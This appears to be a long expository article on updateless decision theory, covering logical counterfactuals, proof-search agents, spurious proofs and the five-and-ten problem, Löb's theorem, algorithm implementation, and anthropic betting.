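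The false positive may do less damage to an agent that chooses by comparing consequences. Suppose such an agent consults the digit only to break ties. An outside reasoner can correctly report that the agent's choice and the printed digit are correlated, as long as the agent has no preference about the digit. If the agent wanted an odd digit and trusted the report, it would return 1 for that reason. There would then be no tie to break, so its choice would no longer follow the digit and the report would be wrong. This doesn't protect an agent hard-wired to follow the digit, but such an agent doesn't choose by comparing consequences.

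Some mathematical facts do seem to include the agent. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai considered preferences over all mathematical structures, since we can't rule out that they all exist physically. An agent with such preferences would try to optimise the parts of mathematics that it can reason about and that depend logically on its decisions. *ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy*, a LessWrong post, mentions a UDT agent that controls bits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually stops. The constant's digits encode which programs stop, and one of these programs can be written to stop only if agent() returns 1. The definition of the constant therefore covers the agent's code, unlike the definition of pi.

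One participant in an online debate found it plausible that anything that depends on an agent has the agent somewhere in its computation or its past. For instance, the transcript of a conversation isn't conscious, but its words are there because someone spoke them. Another participant objected that a reliable predictor could tell the agent that a certain box will give the same output as the agent, even if the box always returns the same fixed answer. The first participant then gave a harder example, in which the predictor says that the direction the agent is about to turn its head matches the orbit of a certain asteroid. Supposing that the agent turns left then implies a different orbit than supposing that it turns right. The first participant answered that the predictor presumably chose the asteroid, or the rule for matching orbits with directions, after working out what the agent would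 do, which puts the agent in the predictor's past, but admitted that the case was still difficult because the agent already knows which asteroid the predictor picked.

UDT handles the asteroid case by setting observations aside. Before the announcement, only its content depends on the agent's output, not the asteroid's orbit. The digit of pi remains a counterexample unless dependence is defined more narrowly, which the first participant was willing to do.

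### Whether a physical process runs an algorithm

A world program is written in a formal language, so whether a given line calls agent() is a definite fact. It is less clear which algorithm a physical object runs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) compared an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one, so it displays −5 for 2 + 3. The device is adding if people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but it is computing the negative of the sum if they use the sign as we do, and nothing in the hardware determines which description is correct.

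MacAskill criticized functional decision theory, a relative of UDT in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, base the theory on the idea that all implementations of a function give the same result for logical rather than causal reasons. MacAskill argued that there is no real fact about whether a physical process implements a given algorithm, and that the theory's recommendations are therefore indeterminate.

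Oesterheld similarly suspected that claims about which algorithm a physical process implements could not be objectively true or false, since there seemed to be no way to test them. A commenter concluded that no decision theory could then be objectively correct, because even the existence of agents would not be an objective matter. Oesterheld partly agreed, and compared decision theories to prior probabilities, axioms and goals, which people use to justify other things but can't justify in turn. The commenter replied that a starting point without a justification may still be right or wrong about reality.

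The counterfactual test handles the calculators with little difficulty. Each calculator's display determines the other's, so a world containing the foreign calculator depends on the ordinary calculator's output under both descriptions.

Defenders of UDT also reply to the claim that nobody can test such connections. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no working computer that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, for n greater than 2, will ever find any. People who are unsure whether a particular machine is carrying out this search can examine it. On this view, what an agent program returns is a mathematical fact of the same sort, with the same kind of physical consequences. This is a good reply when the question is how a machine will behave, but examining behaviour doesn't show which processes have the same experiences.

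### Two button problems

Implementation matters to Oesterheld because applying most decision theories begins with finding the agent in the world. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, given that the agent takes it. Like causal decision theory, it uses probabilities that take the agent's observations into account. In Oesterheld's example, five possible worlds have equal prior probability. Two contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that observes what the agent has observed. The agent discards these three and gives the remaining two a probability of 1/2 each. To do this, it has to recognise agents and their observations in a purely physical description.

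He devised two problems in which the answer depends on this step. In "One Button Per Agent", two similar agents with the same utility function are in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates 1 unit of utility and agent 2's button creates −50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. Should you press your button?

If agent 2 also counts as an instance of you, you may be either agent. If both are equally likely, the average effect of pressing your own button is (1 − 50)/2, or −24.5, so even a causal decision theorist refrains. If agent 2 doesn't count as you, the causal theorist presses and gains 1. An evidential theorist still refrains if the agents are strongly correlated, because pressing is then evidence that agent 2 presses too. She prefers to refrain whenever pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses by more than two percentage points, since 50 × 0.02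 = 1.

In "One Button Per World", the evidential theorist's decision depends just as much on whether a similar agent is similar enough to be you. There are two possible worlds, only one of which is actual, and each contains one agent with one button. Pressing the button creates 1 unit in world 1 and −50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the agent in world 2 is also an instance of you, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing is again worth −24.5 on average. If it is not, you can infer from your existence that world 2 isn't actual, and both theories tell you to press.

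UDT's rule doesn't need that judgment, because similarity matters only through d, the increase in the probability that the other agent presses when the reasoner supposes that agent() presses. If we write each world as a program and give the two programs equal weight, pressing changes the expected total by (1 − 50d)/2 in "One Button Per World" and by 1 − 50d in "One Button Per Agent". In both problems the agent should press if d is less than 0.02 and refrain if it is more.

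### Logical zombies and Wei Dai's reply

Oesterheld avoided the problem by not asking which worlds contain the agent. His variant of evidential decision theory adds to every world model an extra entity that represents the agent and has no physical influence on that world. The agent then reasons as if it were certain to be this entity. He called the entity a logical zombie, a term Benja Fallenstein had used for a person who doesn't exist but would if someone ran the program that computes their thoughts. Oesterheld treats the zombies as a useful fiction.

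The agent affects the real world only through correlations between the zombie's choice and what happens there. In "One Button Per Agent" it refrains, since its refraining is correlated with both agents refraining. It may give a high probability to a world that contains only rocks, but this does no harm because the rocks' behaviour isn't correlated with its choice. Causal decision theory can't use the same approach, because a zombie causes nothing and all its actions would therefore be equally good, unless one redefines causation so that the zombie "logically causes" what physical copies do.

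"One Button Per World" shows the drawback. An agent of this kind never uses its own existence to rule out a world, so it refrains from pressing in case world 2 is actual. Oesterheld said that it refrains even if world 2 very obviously contains no instance of it, as long as something there behaves in a way that correlates with its choice. An agent that is in fact in world 1 therefore gives up a sure gain because of a world that ordinary reasoning would have ruled out. Oesterheld had no special moral concern for worlds that don't exist, and he found that not updating on one's own existence is often counterintuitive. He also conceded that one could call the method a very wrong answer to the original question, since it locates the agent in a fiction rather than in its real instances.

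Wei Dai replied that the original UDT already handled naturalized induction in this way. He had meant UDT to be a variant of evidential decision theory in which the "action" is the fact that a given source code implements a given policy. He preferred this evidential version to the causal one favoured at MIRI because it was simpler, and asked what the zombies added. Oesterheld answered that UDT was not fully formalized, because its counterfactuals came from an unspecified mathematical intuition module, while his own theory seemed easy to specify. He added that someone would first have to solve naturalized induction, which considerably weakens the claim. He agreed that the two theories might well coincide but said that his motivation was different, because others had abandoned evidential decision theory over cases that he did not regard as counterexamples.

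### What UDT still needs for choosing

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Rob Bensinger described UDT as a bold way of doing without rules that connect experience with physics, because UDT has no hypotheses to update. He left open whether this solved the problem of naturalized induction. The button problems support a limited version of the claim, that the agent can choose well without ever concluding "I am here".

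The agent still has to know what follows from its output in each world. If a physical theory describes a camera, a chip and a motor, for example, the reasoning must establish that the motor starts if S returns a certain string. In an exchange about bridge hypotheses, one side regarded this approach as a solution, because any capable reasoner needs a general way to apply mathematics to physical systems anyway. The other side replied that merging two unsolved problems is progress only if the combined problem is easier, and that the approach also lacked a starting set of weighted possible universes.

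The same exchange raised the question of inputs. A UDT agent chooses a map from sensory data to actions, so something must already have encoded the data as a string, and something must pass the chosen output to the motors. If the agent acquires a new sensor, its old map has no entries for the new data. An agent using a bridge hypothesis could treat the new sensor's readings as one more kind of event to learn about. A UDT agent would have to treat the upgrade as building a successor, and UDT's defenders had no finished account of how an agent should reason about successors.

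Preferences can also bring back the problem of location. The Newcomb program returns the agent's own winnings, but the program's author has already decided whose money to count. Suppose an agent wants to be rich in a world where two people run its code and have separate bank accounts. Its utility function has to specify an account, but the test is positive for both people and gives no reason to prefer either account. UDT avoids this problem by defining utility over whole world histories, which suits an agent that wants less disease in the world better than one that wants to be healthy itself.

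### Counting observers

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about what follows from the fact that one exists and has certain experiences. Suppose one person wakes in a sealed room if a fair coin lands heads, and a hundred people wake in identical rooms if it lands tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, someone who wakes should reason as if she were a random member of the observers in the actual world, which leaves her probability for tails at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, she should give more weight to worlds with more observers like her, which raises it to 100/101.

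A UDT agent can bet without settling this. Everyone who wakes runs the same code on the same input, so they all make the same choice. Suppose each is offered a ticket that costs x dollars and pays 1 dollar if the coin landed tails. If the agent cares about everyone's total winnings, buying loses x after heads and gains 100(1 − x) after tails, so it should buy at any price below 100/101 of a dollar. If it cares about the average per person, it should buy only below 50 cents. The two prices correspond to the two probabilities, but they differ because of the utility function.

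Wei Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, had already suggested interpreting the weights on outcomes as how much one cares about them, so the weights can be subjective. A robot that treats the weights as probabilities could run the same code as one that treats them as degrees of concern.

The person in the room can't learn from this what to expect when she opens the door. We also can't count observers by counting the worlds with a positive result. Those worlds include the ones with the predictor that multiplied two numbers, the program that worked out only the first bit, and the program that printed a digit of pi. If the agent looks only at returned values, the positive results leave out a copy whose answer the world program doesn't use, although that copy may have experiences like anyone else's. Counting observers requires a criterion for which computations a world runs, which infra-Bayesian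 physicalism is meant to provide.

Fallenstein's use of logical zombies shows how much a person's choice can differ from the one their expectations would favor. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin with a one-in-a-thousand chance of heads and tells you that it landed heads. You can now save humanity or destroy it. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have saved humanity only if it predicted that you would choose destruction after heads. A policy of choosing destruction therefore saves humanity in 999 cases out of 1,000, and Fallenstein accepted it as probably the right choice. But suppose that Omega predicts without running anyone's mind, and that only minds that run are conscious. Then the only person who consciously makes this choice is in the world where humanity is about to die. Fallenstein concluded that this person should choose destruction and be deeply sad about it.

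## From truth to provability: running the test by proof search

To run the counterfactual test, a program needs a way to check what follows from supposing that agent() returns 2. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss using graphical models and proof search to reason about counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose suppositions are impossible. Proof search lists formal proofs and acts on the theorems found. It works with material implications such as "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000". Since any such implication is true when its first half is false, the method needs a way to pick out the useful ones.

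### Why true implications are not enough

In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Benja Fallenstein showed what goes wrong if an agent relies on truth alone. The world program in the example is very simple:

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

The agent calls a function that gives a probability for any logical statement. For each action, it multiplies every possible utility by the probability that the action implies that utility, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total.

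Suppose the function gives 99% to "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1" and 99% to "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5". If the remaining 1% goes to a utility of 0 in both cases, the totals are 0.99 for action 1 and 4.95 for action 2. The agent returns 2 and gets 5, when it could have had 1,000. Yet both statements are true, the first because the agent doesn't return 1 and the second because it describes what happened.

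Fallenstein's earlier idea of judging such functions by how much probability they give to false statements doesn't work, because a good function scores no better than a misleading one. If a function favours "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5", the agent returns 1, and again both statements are true. The statements favoured by the misleading function are also true, because the agent that uses it never takes action 1.

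One reply concluded that the "mathematical intuition" in Wei Dai's version of UDT could be completely truthful and still evil, since true statements aren't necessarily provable. But requiring provability in principle is not strict enough either, because if the universe is computable, the silly implications are provable as well as true, as Slepnev noted in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). For instance, if the agent in Fallenstein's example returns 2, PA proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1".

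*Notion of preference in ambient control* (2010), Nesov's sequel to his post on constant programs, distinguishes what is provable from what the agent can prove. An agent has to stop searching for proofs and act, so it proves only some of the provable statements. It may fail to derive a contradiction from an inconsistent set of statements.

### Slepnev's agent

Slepnev's 2010 agent looks through all proofs up to some maximum length. It notes every theorem of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u", finds the one with the largest u, and returns the corresponding a. In outline, for a choice between actions 1 and 2:

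```
def agent():
    action, value = 2, -infinity
    for proof in all_proofs(max_length):
        if proof proves "agent() = a implies world() = u" and u > value:
            action, value = a, u
    return action
```

The starting action, 2, matters only if the search finds nothing. Slepnev suggested returning zero or a random action in that case.

The program stops even if a world calls it twice, as in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies, a case where a commenter worried it would run forever. The agent only checks proofs about world() and itself, without running either, and there are finitely many proofs below the limit.

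In Newcomb's problem, the search finds a short proof about taking one box:

1. Suppose agent() = 1.
2. Then "prediction" is 1, so the closed box holds 1,000,000.
3. "choice" is also 1, so world() returns the contents of the closed box.
4. Therefore agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000.

A similar proof shows that agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000. Both proofs only trace the value of agent() from its call sites to the end of the world program, without using any information about how agent() works.

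Slepnev pointed out that a programmer could write this agent in any ordinary language, but he agreed that it was completely impractical. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and a commenter doubted that the search could finish even for this toy problem. Slepnev thought a more realistic agent might be a "listener", which accepts proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory, instead of having to find them itself.

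### Why the agent takes one box

The two short proofs do not settle the matter, because the search might also turn up a theorem that promises more than 1,000,000 for taking both boxes. To rule this out, we need two premises about the search and one about the world:

- The length limit is high enough for the search to find the proof of "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000".
- The proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.
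- If agent() returns 2, world() returns 1,000.

Suppose the agent returned 2. It always acts on the largest value it has found, so it must have found a proof of "agent() = 2 implies world() = u", with u at least 1,000,000. The proof system is sound, so the implication is true, and since the agent returned 2, world() must return u. But world() returns only 1,000 in this case. This contradiction means the agent does not return 2, so it returns 1.

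Slepnev called the reason "very weird". As with Nesov's moral arguments, the agent makes the first half of the winning theorem true by acting on it, so if the proof system is sound, the agent gets the utility stated in the second half. In Fallenstein's example, the misleading statement about action 1 was never tested this way because it lost the comparison. It could do harm because the function gave no weight to the statement of that action's actual utility. Slepnev's agent finds that statement if its proof is short enough, and a statement giving a lower utility for the same action can't displace it.

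The argument also applies to other worlds where short proofs connect each action with a value. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, the agent can prove that both copies cooperate if agent() cooperates and that both defect if agent() defects, so it cooperates.

It does not carry over to worlds that respond to anything other than the agent's output. A world program could penalise one design by reading the agent's source code or measuring how long the agent takes. Slepnev noted that no agent can do well in every world of this kind.

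Fallenstein also pointed out that the argument shows that the agent returns 1 and that world() returns 1,000,000, but doesn't show in any similar sense that world() would have returned 1,000 if the agent had returned 2. The only clear meaning of that counterfactual here is that the search found a certain theorem.

### Why rejected actions seem to have consistent consequences

The agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2" contradicts the axioms of arithmetic. Nesov explained why the agent normally doesn't find this contradiction when it reasons about taking both boxes.

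Suppose the search found proofs of both "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 2,000". Together they show that agent() = 2 implies a contradiction, from which anything follows. With a few more lines, the agent could then prove "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000". That is more than the world program really pays for any action, so the agent would return 2. World() would still return 1,000, so the proof system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, the search can therefore find such a pair of proofs only when the extra lines would take the combined proof over the length limit.

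A commenter objected that deriving a contradiction from a statement is a standard way to refute it, so the agent might conclude that it won't return 2. Nesov agreed that the refutation would be valid, but it would also allow the agent to prove any value for action 2, which would break the algorithm.

This explanation relies on the agent being open to offers of any size. Suppose the agent ignored any value above 1,000,000 and broke ties in favour of one box. Anyone who knew that the short proof for one box was within the limit could tell from the agent's code that it returns 1, since nothing could beat that offer. The agent might find this argument too, and so prove that agent() is not 2. It could then prove both "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000", so taking both boxes would no longer have one consistent consequence. The agent would still take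 one box, because the proof that it chooses correctly doesn't depend on the range of utilities.

Nothing in the world program determines what the length limit should be, so Slepnev later called it a "magic constant". If the limit is too low, the agent won't find the genuine proofs. One commenter suggested that the agent use unfinished proofs by looking for theorems of the form "X and agent() = a imply world() = u", where X is an unproved assumption, and giving less weight to longer assumptions. But X can be "0 = 1", which is very short and implies world() = u for every u, so the weighted sums would be useless.

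Without a limit on its search, the agent may search forever and never act. In a formal restatement of Slepnev's model, Benson-Tilsen (2014) gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a search will ever end. The agent chooses once it has proved one implication for each available action. The order of the search therefore matters, because an agent that stops at its first theorem about an action may stop at a misleading one and never reach one that shows what the action would lead to. Löb's theorem provides a way for this to happen.

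### What the agent cannot prove about itself

Slepnev's agent has its own source code and can check an enormous number of proofs, but it can't work out early in the search what it will do. Suppose it proved "agent() = 1" with a proof well below the maximum length. It could then prove "agent() is not 2", and from this "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000". It would return 2, contradicting what it had proved. As a commenter on Nesov's post observed, the agent can prove its own action only with a proof so close to the maximum length that these further steps would exceed it.

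*Notion of preference in ambient control* explains that learning the outcome in advance would cause the same trouble. If the agent knew that world() = 1,000,000 and then proved "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000", it could infer that returning 2 would make world() equal to both numbers. From this contradiction, the agent could again prove any offer for action 2.

The agent can't prove that agent() returns 1 in either of the two obvious ways. A step-by-step record of its own run would be far longer than the proof limit, because the run goes through every proof up to that limit. The short argument that it takes one box assumes that the proof system is sound, and by Gödel's second theorem PA can't prove even its own consistency. A reader of Slepnev's post asked why the agent couldn't reuse the short argument, and then found this answer.

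Another commenter tried to avoid the whole search by giving the agent its decision rule as an axiom. With the numbering used here, the agent would assume that it returns 1 or 2, and also:

If agent() = a implies world() = u, and agent() = b implies world() = v, where u > v, then agent() does not return b.

From the two genuine implications, this agent quickly infers that it does not return 2, so it returns 1. But "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" is now provable as well, because its first half is false. Since action 1 gives only 1,000,000, the axiom then implies that agent() is not 1, so the agent's assumptions lead to a contradiction.

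The reply was that rules linking arguments to actions should not be part of the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. PA can reason about the source code of Slepnev's agent, which contains the rule for choosing, but that rule applies to implications that the search proves, whereas the axiom applies to implications that are true. PA can't in general infer a statement from the claim that it has a proof, so it avoids the contradiction.

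A reasoner outside the agent, by contrast, may have the extra computing power needed to run agent() and see that the output is 1. It can then prove "agent() = 2 implies world() = u" for every number u, so provability no longer distinguishes the correct value, 1,000, from any other.

The extra knowledge can also make the counterfactual test give a false positive in a world that has nothing to do with the agent. If the world program always returns 5, Slepnev's agent proves that both actions imply 5 and can't find a short proof of any other value for either, so the test is correctly negative. The outside reasoner can prove that agent() = 1 implies 5 and that agent() = 2 implies 7, so its test can be positive.

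Slepnev accordingly claimed only to have explained how an agent can make suppositions about itself. If one agent reasons about another in this way, he wrote, "it will fail miserably". Even a slight difference between the players' payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma can cause difficulties, because neither player can then treat the other's choice as a copy of its own. To predict that the other will cooperate, a player would have to prove that the other's search won't find a higher payoff for defecting, which again amounts to assuming that the proof system is consistent. Slepnev saw no way to make his agent work in such games, so a proof-searching player may miss a connection that an observer would expect to find.

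### Replacing the agent's code with a number

Replacing agent() with a number in the world program would avoid impossible suppositions, but in Nesov's world2() this method missed the predictor's copy of the agent, agent2(), because its code is different. The natural remedy is to first rewrite the world program so that every copy of the agent appears as an explicit call to agent(), and then make the replacement.

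The post *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* led to a debate about an approach of this kind. Its author hoped that replacing one program inside another would avoid the need to assume several logical facts that exclude each other. A commenter replied that the problem was still the same, because these two statements are equivalent for any programs A and B:

- It is provable that A() = 1 implies B() = 2.
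- There is a program C, provably equivalent to B, that provably returns 2 once every exact instance of A in C has been replaced by 1.

Here "provably equivalent" means the proof system proves B() = C(). An exact instance of A is a call to A from which the rest of the program uses only the returned value. We also assume the programs stop.

To get from the implication to the replacement, let C be this program:

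```
def C():
    if A() == 1:
        return 2
    else:
        return B()
```

If A() = 1, then C returns 2, and by the implication B also returns 2. If A() is anything else, C returns B(). The two programs therefore always return the same value, and since the implication is provable, so is their equivalence. Replacing A() with 1 turns the test on the second line into "if 1 == 1", so the edited program returns 2 without calling B.

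For the other direction, suppose C is provably equivalent to B and the edited version of C provably returns 2. We can then reason inside the proof system. If A() = 1, each call to A in C yields 1, which is what the edited version has in place of the call, so C and the edited version return the same value. C therefore returns 2, and so does B, because they are equivalent. This proves that A() = 1 implies B() = 2.

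This last step relies on the condition that the program uses only the value of each call. If C measured how long A took to run, for example, replacing A with the number 1 could change the result even though A() = 1.

In world2(), the good choice of C is the original Newcomb program. An agent that can prove agent2() = agent() can prove that the two world programs are equivalent. Replacing agent() with 1 or 2 throughout the original program then gives the values in the implications that Slepnev's agent would look for.

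But the rule allows bad choices of C as well. The same debate produced a general recipe for them. Suppose that agent() returns 1 and the reasoner can prove it. Then the reasoner can also prove that the Newcomb program is equivalent to a program that returns

1,000,000 + x × (agent() − 1)

for any fixed number x, because the part in brackets is zero. Replacing agent() with 2 gives 1,000,000 + x. If x is −999,000, the result is 1,000, which is the right answer. If x is 1,000, it is 1,001,000, and taking both boxes looks like the better choice. Both programs are provably equivalent to the Newcomb program, so equivalence alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Each of the reasoner's bad implications corresponds to a bad way of rewriting the world, and each good one to a good way.

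The post proposes a stricter rule that replaces only those parts of the world program that are themselves provably equivalent to the agent, rather than allowing arbitrary rewriting. This rule handles world2() correctly because it replaces both agent() and agent2(). If the world contains nothing equivalent to the agent, the rule leaves it unchanged, and the test is negative.

The stricter rule still depends on how much the reasoner knows. If the reasoner can prove that agent() returns 1, then any part of the program that returns 1 is provably equivalent to the agent. The Newcomb program compares the prediction and the choice with the number 1, so the rule would let us replace these 1s too. When we substitute 2 everywhere, the program checks whether the prediction is 2, fills the closed box, and then treats the output 2 as taking only that box. It returns 1,000,000, which is not the payoff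 for taking both boxes.

The rule also assumes that the world has recognisable parts. The commenter asked what would count as a subprogram if the world were a grid of cells in the Game of Life, whose simple rules let patterns of cells act as computers. Some of those computers might run the agent's code. The author agreed that saying which patterns compute a given function is a deep problem, but replied that functional decision theory faces it too.

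The same difficulty had come up in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where a commenter wanted to separate the universe into the agent and everything else. The reply was that nobody knew how to "factor" one program by another, which would mean finding everything in the universe that correlates with the agent. By the equivalence, replacing all the disguised copies correctly is the same problem as finding the right implications.

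## Spurious counterfactuals: how a valid proof can mislead the test

A spurious counterfactual is a provable statement "agent() = a implies world() = u" that holds only because agent() does not return a, and that is wrong about what would happen if it did. For example, if PA proves that agent() is not 10, it also proves "agent() = 10 implies world() = u" for every number u. *Decision Theories* points out that an agent with a sound proof system can't prove a spurious counterfactual about the action it takes, because agent() = a is then true, so world() = u must be true too. The mistakes therefore all concern actions the agent rejects, but a mistake about the best action can be the reason the agent rejects it.

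### The five-and-ten problem

A person may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about the money. With outputs 5 and 10, the world program is:

```
def world():
    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5
```

Suppose the agent goes through proofs in some order and acts on the first one that gives a value for both actions:

```
def agent():
    for proof in all_proofs():
        if proof proves "(agent() = 5 implies world() = x) and (agent() = 10 implies world() = y)":
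            return 5 if x > y else 10
```

A short proof shows that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. If the agent finds it first, it takes the ten dollars. But let p be the statement "agent() = 5 implies world() = 5, and agent() = 10 implies world() = 0", and consider this argument:

1. Suppose that p has a proof.
2. (*) The agent finds a proof of p before any proof that favours 10.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, it stops there and returns 5.
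4. world() therefore returns 5, so the first half of p is true.
5. agent() does not return 10, so the second half of p is true too.

If all these steps can be carried out in PA, then PA proves "if p is provable, then p". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p. The agent finds the proof and takes five dollars, although PA has proved nothing false.

The step with the asterisk is the one that can fail, because a proof of p may exist but not be the first proof the agent finds. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises this as an objection to the whole derivation. To justify the step, the agent would have to prove that no rival proof comes earlier in its search. The obvious way is to show that a provable statement never has a shorter disproof, but the agent can't prove that about its own proof system.

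*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) marks the corresponding steps in a longer derivation and explains that they can't always be available. If they were, the same derivation with the two actions swapped would prove that the agent takes ten dollars, and PA would be inconsistent. The steps require detailed knowledge of the agent's search order.

His model shows how an agent can have that knowledge. The agent asks an oracle whether PA proves a given statement. For each action it tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one for which the implication is provable. Then it takes the action with the higher recorded value. Suppose it tries 5 first for action 5, and 0 first for action 10. The gap in the argument now closes:

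1. Suppose PA proves that agent() is not 10.
2. Then PA also proves "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0". The agent asks about 0 first, so it records 0 for action 10.
3. For action 5 it asks about 5 first, which is provable from the world program, so it records 5.
4. It returns 5, so agent() is not 10.

This reasoning can be formalized in PA, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof that agent() is not 10. The agent takes five dollars. If it had tried the value 10 first for action 10, it would have recorded the correct value and taken ten dollars. Benson-Tilsen's repair relies on choosing the order well.

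### Why the argument favours one action

Demski and Garrabrant use a simpler agent that spends a limited time looking for theorems that imply 5 does better than 10. It returns 5 if it finds one and 10 otherwise. Every theorem that could end the search leads to 5, so the reasoning in PA doesn't depend on which one comes first. If the agent has enough time, it always takes the five dollars.

Readers of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same material, asked why a mirror-image argument wouldn't show that this agent takes 10. Demski answered that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code, and one reader had already worked out the details. A proof in PA that the agent returns 5 only needs a theorem favouring 5 to exist, whereas a proof that it returns 10 would have to show that the search finds no such theorem. The obvious argument for that assumes that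 the proof system is consistent.

The design looks rigged, but Demski said someone had once seriously proposed something like it. An agent that accepts theorems favouring either action may have the same bias hidden in its search order. People who build theorem provers usually think of the search as a way of finding fixed theorems, so they have little reason to suspect that its order might affect which statements about the agent are true.

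Further thought doesn't help an agent that has gone wrong in this way, because p is true and the agent can only confirm it. The agent also gets no evidence from experience, since it never takes the ten dollars. Demski contrasted this with a person who always takes the ten and has some absurd belief about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five". That belief does no harm because the person still takes the better bill, whereas the formal agent's absurd belief is about the better bill and keeps the agent from taking it.

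*Decision Theories* rejects forbidding the agent to use statements about its own output in its proofs, because arithmetic can refer to the agent indirectly. A formula that seems to be about ordinary numbers may encode a statement about what the agent returns, and no program can recognise every such encoding. If the agent instead treated its output as a free variable and ignored what it knows about its own code, this would remove the spurious proof, as Demski agreed, but the agent would also lose its means of recognising itself elsewhere, as it has to in Nesov's world2().

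### A biased proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, and others asked for an exact example. Nesov doubted at first that anyone could mislead an agent by supplying it with a proof. He reasoned that the proof would have to describe what the agent does after reading it, so it would have to contain a description of itself and could never be long enough.

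In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012), Slepnev, writing under his username, got around this with a program Q() that generates the proof. The statements in the proof can mention Q() by its short code instead of quoting its output. With minor changes to the notation, the set-up is:

```
def world():
    return 5 if agent(Q()) == 1 else 10

def agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that "agent(Q()) = a implies world() = u,
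                                and agent(Q()) != a implies world() <= u":
        return a
    else:
        choose by some other means
```

The agent receives a proof from Slepnev's Q() and acts on it only if it is valid and shows that some action is at least as good as all others. Every other action is better than action 1. Let X be the statement "agent(Q()) = 1 implies world() = 5, and agent(Q()) ≠ 1 implies world() ≤ 5". Q() goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of X, and returns it.

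If X is provable, Q() finds a proof, the agent accepts it and returns 1, and world() returns 5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. PA can verify all this from the code, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X too. The agent receives a valid proof that action 1 is best, and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

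This argument doesn't depend on the order of the search, because Q() ignores every proof except a proof of X. According to Nesov, the search is dangerous because it accepts only a spurious argument and the agent acts on the result. Together, these features ensure that X is true if it is provable. An ordinary search accepts any suitable proof, so it may stop at a natural one, and the existence of a proof of X doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it.

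Slepnev concluded that the "mathematical intuition" in UDT has to do more than return valid arguments, since valid arguments could make the agent choose any action. He also described how a search could become biased by accident. If the programmer adds a long computation to the branch of world() that returns 10, the natural proof that 10 is available has to work through that computation. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because the agent never enters that branch and the proof can skip it. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

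Searching for proofs in order of length therefore protects the agent only partly. Demski and Garrabrant expect it to give the right answer in the plain five-and-ten problem, where the genuine proofs are very short, but not if the world program is hard enough to predict. It is less clear whether someone could design a world to mislead any length-ordered search. *Decision Theories* reports that a commenter had proved that a game with malicious code could mislead an agent with a good inference module. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, the same commenter tried several worlds that search for proofs about the agent before deciding what to pay. Slepnev found gaps in these attempts, including a step in one proof that doesn't hold for every agent and world.

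An argument from an action back to its cause can also mislead. If Demski and Garrabrant's agent returns 5, its search must have found a theorem favouring 5, so supposing that the agent returns 5 implies that such a theorem exists. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* calls this reasoning "causally backwards". It is logically valid, but we regard the proof search as the cause of the action, and wouldn't expect a different action to change what the search had found.

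### A false positive and a false negative

The counterfactual test compares what follows from different outputs, but the agent produces only one of them. If the proof system is sound, the consequences it proves for that output are true. Those it proves for any other output may be spurious, so the test can find the agent's algorithm in a world program that doesn't contain it, or miss it in one that does.

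An outside reasoner that already knows the agent's output can get a false positive in a world that always returns 5. The agent can make the same mistake about itself:

```
def world():
    return 5
```

The test should give a negative result here. Suppose Benson-Tilsen's agent examines this world, again trying outcome 5 first for action 5 and outcome 0 first for action 10. The argument that led it to take five dollars still works, because it used only the fact that world() returns 5 if agent() returns 5. So PA proves that agent() is not 10, and the agent records 5 for action 5 and 0 for action 10. The statement "agent() = 10 implies world() = 5" is just as provable as "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0", and anyone reading the program would prefer it, but the agent has already stopped looking for proofs. Because the two recorded outcomes differ, the test gives a positive result for a world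 that has nothing to do with the agent.

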